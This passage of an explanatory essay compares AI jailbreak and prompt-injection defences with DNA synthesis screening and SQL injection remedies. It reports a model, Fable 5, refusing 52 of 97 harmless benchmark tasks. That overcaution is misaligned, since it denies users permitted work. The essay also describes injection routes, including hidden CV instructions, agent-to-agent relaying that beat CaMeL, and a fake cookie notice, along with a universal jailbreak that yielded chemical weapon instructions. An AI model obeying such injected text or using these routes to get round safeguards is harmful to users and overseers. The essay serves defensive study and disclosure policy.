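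The two later figures probably describe different sets of variants. The 72% seems to cover all variants, including many unlikely to work, while the 97% covers those most likely to keep their function. The 97% figure matters more, because a toxin that doesn't work is harmless. Subtracting 23% from either figure would be misleading, because the 23% describes a single tool.

The patch has held up so far. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the patched software against another form of evasion. Two of the four tools resisted it without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. The researchers also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins suggesting that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the patched software and still keep it working. This resembles the jailbreak tax,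 since the disguise makes the result less useful to the attacker. The protection may not last either, and Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve.

The repair was slower than Anthropic's three-week repair of Fable 5, but the researchers had to coordinate fixes to several companies' software, whereas Anthropic controlled its own. They told the wider industry about the flaw and the patch in about July 2024, nine months after finding the flaw. They kept it secret until then, which protects people only if nobody else discovers it.

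The Tech (2025) reports that *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for others to reproduce. The researchers then had a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, control access to the sensitive material. They divided the material into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software had flagged, and the code. Applicants normally need to belong to a recognisable institution and give a reason for wanting the material, and anyone turned down receives an explanation. The researchers modelled this process on the checks that DNA companies make on customers.

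### Companies that don't screen

Screening protects the public only where companies do it, and Ticong notes that some don't screen at all. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which are for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and for attackers to have a hard time finding out which providers would let an order through.

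The second goal matters a great deal. If 80% of companies screen, an attacker who chooses blindly has a 20% chance of picking one that doesn't, while an attacker who knows which ones don't screen can go directly to one of them. Reporting flagged orders also helps, because a wrong guess may then lead to an investigation instead of just a refusal.

The United States made DNA synthesis screening a condition of federal life-sciences funding on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also red-team the software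 and the suppliers, whereas the previous system relied largely on companies vouching for themselves.

The policy still does not cover privately funded laboratories. The NIH's 1976 guidelines had a similar gap because they bound only researchers it funded. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and both chambers have bipartisan bills. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes one Senate proposal that would cover all companies that sell to US customers and require audits and adversarial tests.

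Other governments are also planning stricter rules. Britain has screening guidance, and Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported in August that the country plans tighter controls on the use of AI in gene-making technology. The European Commission proposed legal duties for DNA suppliers in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US rules could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to comply to keep American customers.

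Benchtop DNA synthesisers pose much the same problem as open-weight models because they run in the user's own laboratory. The US policy requires new machines to refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. As Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, the policy doesn't cover machines already in laboratories. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins. Even this partial remedy wouldn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can buy back every copy of a file.

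Developers protect their AI models unevenly, so AI services also have a weakest provider. But regulators can reach a DNA company more easily than someone who has downloaded a model, because the company has to keep making and shipping a physical product.

### Trusted access for biologists

AI developers have started to verify biologists much as DNA companies verify customers who order sequences of concern. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards for biology. As with DNA orders, the extra check applies mainly to people who want something sensitive, so a student with a question about cells doesn't need to be verified.

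A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question, so identity checks can help where a better classifier can't. They also let an AI developer keep the public filter strict on subjects such as virology.

But approving a person is riskier than approving an order. A DNA company can ask why a customer needs a particular sequence and then ship it to a known address. An AI developer that verifies a biologist may be agreeing in advance to thousands of requests that nobody has written yet. A dishonest employee or a stolen account could do more damage as a result, so the developer still needs to monitor approved users. It could also ask for a separate justification for the most sensitive projects, as DNA companies can for individual orders.

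### Why a model is harder to disable

Biological containment worked because researchers could remove *E. coli*'s ability to survive in a gut while keeping the ability they needed, which was copying DNA in a flask. A model's dangerous and useful knowledge overlap much more, since the facts that help someone make a vaccine may also help someone make a weapon. Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, takes the knowledge away from virologists as well as attackers.

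The overlap is even greater in models that design proteins. In the podcast, Wittmann argues that defences should come more from the system and less from the model, because a model that can design useful proteins can also design harmful ones. People can judge whether a picture is harmful by looking at it, but they can't judge a protein that way. Instructions for making a weapon are usually easier to recognise than a harmful protein, so his argument applies less strongly to chatbots.

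Ticong reports that Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative instead argues that developers should build protections into the design tools themselves. Such protections are desirable because some companies don't screen. However, Wittmann's team used open-source tools, and users could remove many of the protections built into such software.

Google DeepMind is trying to combine the two approaches. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that puts a watermark in AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A DNA company could look for the watermark when it screens an order. This would help with proteins from cooperating developers, but the absence of a watermark wouldn't show that a protein was natural or safe.

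DNA screening can also limit the damage from a jailbreak. Someone who gets instructions from a chatbot may still need to buy DNA from a company that screens orders with its own software and its own information about the customer. A prompt that defeats the chatbot's filter doesn't affect the company's screening, although a capable model might help the attacker plan the purchase. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked for this screening to be made compulsory. Attackers who want working malicious code don't need to order any comparable material, so a jailbreak may give them the finished weapon.

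## What cybersecurity practice shows

Software companies have long had to choose between repairing a flawed program and blocking attacks before they reach it. SQL injection, a flaw known since the 1990s, is a useful comparison because it has both a quick external defence and a proper repair.

### SQL injection and its two remedies

Many websites keep their data in a database and fetch it with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a bank's program joins a fixed command, "find the balance of the customer named", to whatever the customer types. The database receives a single string, with nothing marking which part the customer typed. If an attacker types more SQL instead of a name, the database may run it as part of the command.

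Parameterised queries remove the flaw. The programmer first defines the command with a blank for the customer's text, then passes the text separately. The database treats anything in the blank as a value, so if an attacker types SQL, the database only searches for a customer with that text as their name. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, notes that a blank can't stand for some parts of a command, such as the name of a table. For those parts, the program should accept only values from a fixed list.

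The outer defence is a web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests before they reach the website. An operator who learns of a flaw can add a rule that blocks attempts to exploit it, which is known as virtual patching. OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* explains that operators can't always fix the code right away, because their developers may be busy or the software may belong to another company. A rule that blocks known attack patterns is quick to write but fairly easy to evade. A rule that permits only valid input, such as digits in a field for an order number, is stronger but takes more work. Both kinds of rule can block honest customers, and neither protects against traffic that bypasses the firewall. OWASP therefore recommends working on the rule and the repair at the same time.

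WordPress, the software behind many of the world's websites, needed both a firewall filter and a software fix in July 2026. Two flaws, one of them an SQL injection, together let an attacker take over a site without logging in. WordPress warned the internet company Cloudflare before announcing them. Molteni, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities*, report that Cloudflare's firewall had rules against both flaws by 17:03 UTC on 17 July, the day WordPress released its fix. Attacks began within hours of the fix, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities*. Molteni and colleagues still told customers that the rules were no substitute for updating.

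The repair to the SQL flaw was small. *Unauthenticated SQL Injection in WordPress Core Fixed in 7.0.2* (Wolcott, 2026) explains that the old code cleaned one value only if it arrived in a particular format. The new code turns that value into a list of whole numbers whatever its format. This closes the flaw as firmly as a parameterised query would, because a list of whole numbers can't contain a command.

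A complete fix for a software flaw helps only where developers use it. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI complained that manufacturers were still shipping products with SQL injection flaws, two decades after the remedies became widely known (CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*). The complaint followed attacks on a file-transfer product, which affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

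### Can a model be fixed at the root?

Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 worked much like a virtual patch, since it blocked a reported technique without changing the model. But website operators usually add a firewall rule while they wait for a fix to the code, and it is not clear what the equivalent fix to a model would be.

Prompt injection may have no fix equivalent to the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued this in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate. This resembles SQL injection because the model can treat data as an instruction. But a database handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference.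 A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training it to prioritise some text, or marking the rest as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have.

David C calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Developers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary programs, but he thinks they should assume that a model will remain confusable and limit the damage it can do. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model. He also warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

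This argument is about how current models work and doesn't prove that a model with a firm boundary is impossible. It is consistent with the results of trained defences such as StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which were designed to teach models that boundary but failed against adaptive attacks.

A firm boundary between instructions and data would do little against jailbreaks, because the user is entitled to give instructions. Databases have a similar problem that parameterised queries don't solve. OWASP notes that an attacker can submit a valid value that they have no right to use, such as another customer's account number. The query then works as intended, and only a check on the user's permissions can stop it. A jailbreak is closer to this case, since the service has to decide whether this person may have this answer.

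### Designs that limit a deceived model

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is designed on the assumption that a model can be deceived, and it restricts what can happen afterwards. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes how the system would handle a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder.

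1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the address, send the reminder.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the email can't make it send anything.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. It knows that the address came from an email that an attacker might have written.
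4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address isn't on a trusted list, it can ask the user to approve the message.

The last two steps deal with a weakness in Willison's earlier design, which had the two models but didn't track the data. An attacker couldn't add a step to the plan, but could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address.

CaMeL is a system-level defence, though it isn't a filter in the usual sense. It doesn't try to recognise attacks, so rewording one doesn't help the attacker.

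*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) restates published results from AgentDojo, a test of office tasks, in which no attack on GPT-4o with the CaMeL defence succeeded and the agent completed 54% of ordinary tasks. In the paper's own runs without a defence, GPT-4o completed 83% of ordinary tasks, and 58% of attacks succeeded. A later rerun in *SecureClaw* (2026) also found no successes in 629 attacks, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of CaMeL's protection with one Chinese model came from runs in which the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

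Usefulness falls partly because the privileged model has to write its program before it knows what the tools will return, while an ordinary agent can change its plan as it reads the results. The loss is smaller for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on industrial tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

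The strongest models also seemed to benefit less from CaMeL. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all the improvement came from two older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time on Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger adaptive attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. Fable 5 resisted most attacks but also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test with attacks.

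A simple filter can match CaMeL on the same benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a language model to remove suspicious instructions from tool outputs. No attacks succeeded, and GPT-4o completed 74% of ordinary tasks. They took this partly as a sign that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. A static test can't show whether a defence only recognises the attacks in the test or makes a whole class of attacks impossible by design.

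CaMeL's guarantee has limits. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with CaMeL's policy checks turned off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With the checks on, every attack failed, but usefulness collapsed. Peters-Gill and colleagues also left the policies off and saw far fewer attacks succeed, so the policies' importance depends heavily on the kind of attack. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison notes, as CaMeL's creators acknowledge, that users who receive too many requests for approval may start to approve everything.

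The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. One agent may safely treat an email as data, then copy its text into a message to a second agent, which treats the message as an instruction from its user. Every attack that beat CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests worked this way. Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped all of these attacks, and lowered success on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

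For some tasks, instructions can't be separated from data. If a user tells an agent to read a file and do exactly what it says, whoever wrote the file can instruct the agent. Agents that operate a screen have a related problem, because they have to respond to whatever appears on it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the separation to such agents, but a fake cookie notice got past its extra checks.

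Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a stricter design permanently removes every tool an injection could use. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a computer-checked proof that an injection then can't leak anything that the planned task wouldn't. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the attacker can't observe timing. Removing the tools after the agent has read the text is too late, since the model may already have obeyed an injection. An agent that has to reply to an email it reads can't work this way, but it can ask the user for approval. Dongol shows that the user should then approve the exact message, because if they approve only the act of sending, an injected instruction can use that approval to send private data.

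CaMeL offers no protection against jailbreaks, because it treats the user's request as trustworthy.

### Principles that AI developers have borrowed

AI developers took defence in depth from computer security, which took it from the military. An army that expects to lose its first line of defence prepares others behind it, so that the attacker loses time and strength at each one. The delay helps mainly because it gives the defender time to respond. For a chatbot, this means that layers are more useful when someone reviews the blocked attempts. David C likewise recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. The layers also have to fail independently of each other, and refusals and filters do so only partly.

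Least privilege means giving each program and user only the access their job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in an influential list of security principles in 1975. OWASP gives the example of a login page, which needs to read usernames and passwords but never to change them. For AI agents, David C passes on a simple version of the rule, that a model processing text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. A mail assistant reading a stranger's message would then have no access to the user's private files.

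Least privilege also limits what a jailbroken agent can do, but it doesn't help when the harm comes from the answer itself. The closest equivalent for text is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model's weights, or to let only verified users access a model that has it.

Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed the work factor, an idea from the design of safes and locks. A designer compares the effort needed to break a defence with the attacker's resources, so a password that is useless against one attacker can be enough to stop another. For example, there are 26⁴ = 456,976 four-letter passwords. Someone who types one every ten seconds needs about 53 days to try them all, while a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second.

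AISI's figures in hours and FAR.AI's figures in dollars estimate the work factor for jailbreaks. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that such estimates are unreliable when the attacker can look for a design mistake instead of trying every possibility. People usually find jailbreaks by looking for such mistakes, so the warning applies to these figures too.

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures a description of it. Only the key has to be secret, and its owner can change it easily. AI developers follow this principle in part. Anthropic, for example, has published how it builds its classifiers, but not their weights. It has good reason to withhold the weights, since an attacker with a copy could test millions of prompts in private without risking a ban. But the weights are a poor substitute for a key, because attackers learn a little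 about them from every reply and changing them requires retraining.

### Reporting a jailbreak

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw normally reports it privately, gives the company a few months to fix it, and then publishes it. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center, at a US software institute, has accepted such reports and coordinated fixes when a flaw affects several companies. Some companies also pay for reports through bug bounties. Operators use a shared severity score to help decide what to fix first. The worse of the two WordPress flaws scored 9.8 out of 10.

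In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that people who find jailbreaks have nothing comparable to cybersecurity's disclosure channels. Of the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific way to report a jailbreak. Their bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons required researchers to be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division either excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or had no programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceX's AI division a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

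The companies also judge the severity of each report themselves, usually by unpublished criteria, and have an interest in understating it. The severity scale that Anthropic drafted with other companies after the Fable 5 suspension could help, but it covers only cyber jailbreaks.

The suspension also led Anthropic to open an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which anyone can use without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to run a similar programme year-round that covers all dangerous subjects and pays researchers. They also propose an independent clearing house to grade reports and pass them to every affected company. In July, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to the CERT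 Coordination Center, though it will achieve little unless developers respond.

Google justified its policy by saying that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. This is true of jailbreaks in general, but developers can often block a particular one quickly, as Anthropic did in under three weeks. A quick partial fix is worth having, and a company can make one only for a jailbreak it has heard about.

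Confidentiality is a harder question because a jailbreak may still work after a fix. Publishing the details of a software flaw does little harm once users have installed the patch, but a jailbreak may work again in slightly different words, on another company's model, or on an open-weight model that nobody can recall. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and harmful answers should stay secret. They ask only for the freedom to describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set delay, and to inform governments and other affected companies. That seems a reasonable compromise. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has a professional interest in more open reporting, but he also has more experience of the current system than most people.

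### Patching and retraining

Willison calls a 99% detection rate "a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. If 1% of independent jailbreak attempts succeed, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success. If retraining the model or its filter stops 99% of the attempts that would have succeeded, the attacker needs about 6,900. That might be enough to stop someone who types each prompt by hand and loses an account after a few blocks, but not a program with thousands of accounts. By contrast, once the WordPress flaw is repaired, no number of attempts to exploit it will succeed.

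Software developers can also check a repair more conclusively than AI developers can, because they can read the corrected code and work out why the attack is now impossible. An AI developer who tries an old jailbreak on a retrained model learns only that the model refuses those words. Later training can then undo the improvement, as happened when a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra lost refusals that GPT-6 Astra had.

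A company that hosts its own AI model can change the filter for every user at once. WordPress couldn't do this because it doesn't run most of the websites that use its software. It had to push updates to them, and any site that missed the update kept the flaw. Changing a hosted filter also reveals less to attackers, who have to discover by trial and error what a new classifier blocks. With WordPress, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find what the developers fixed.
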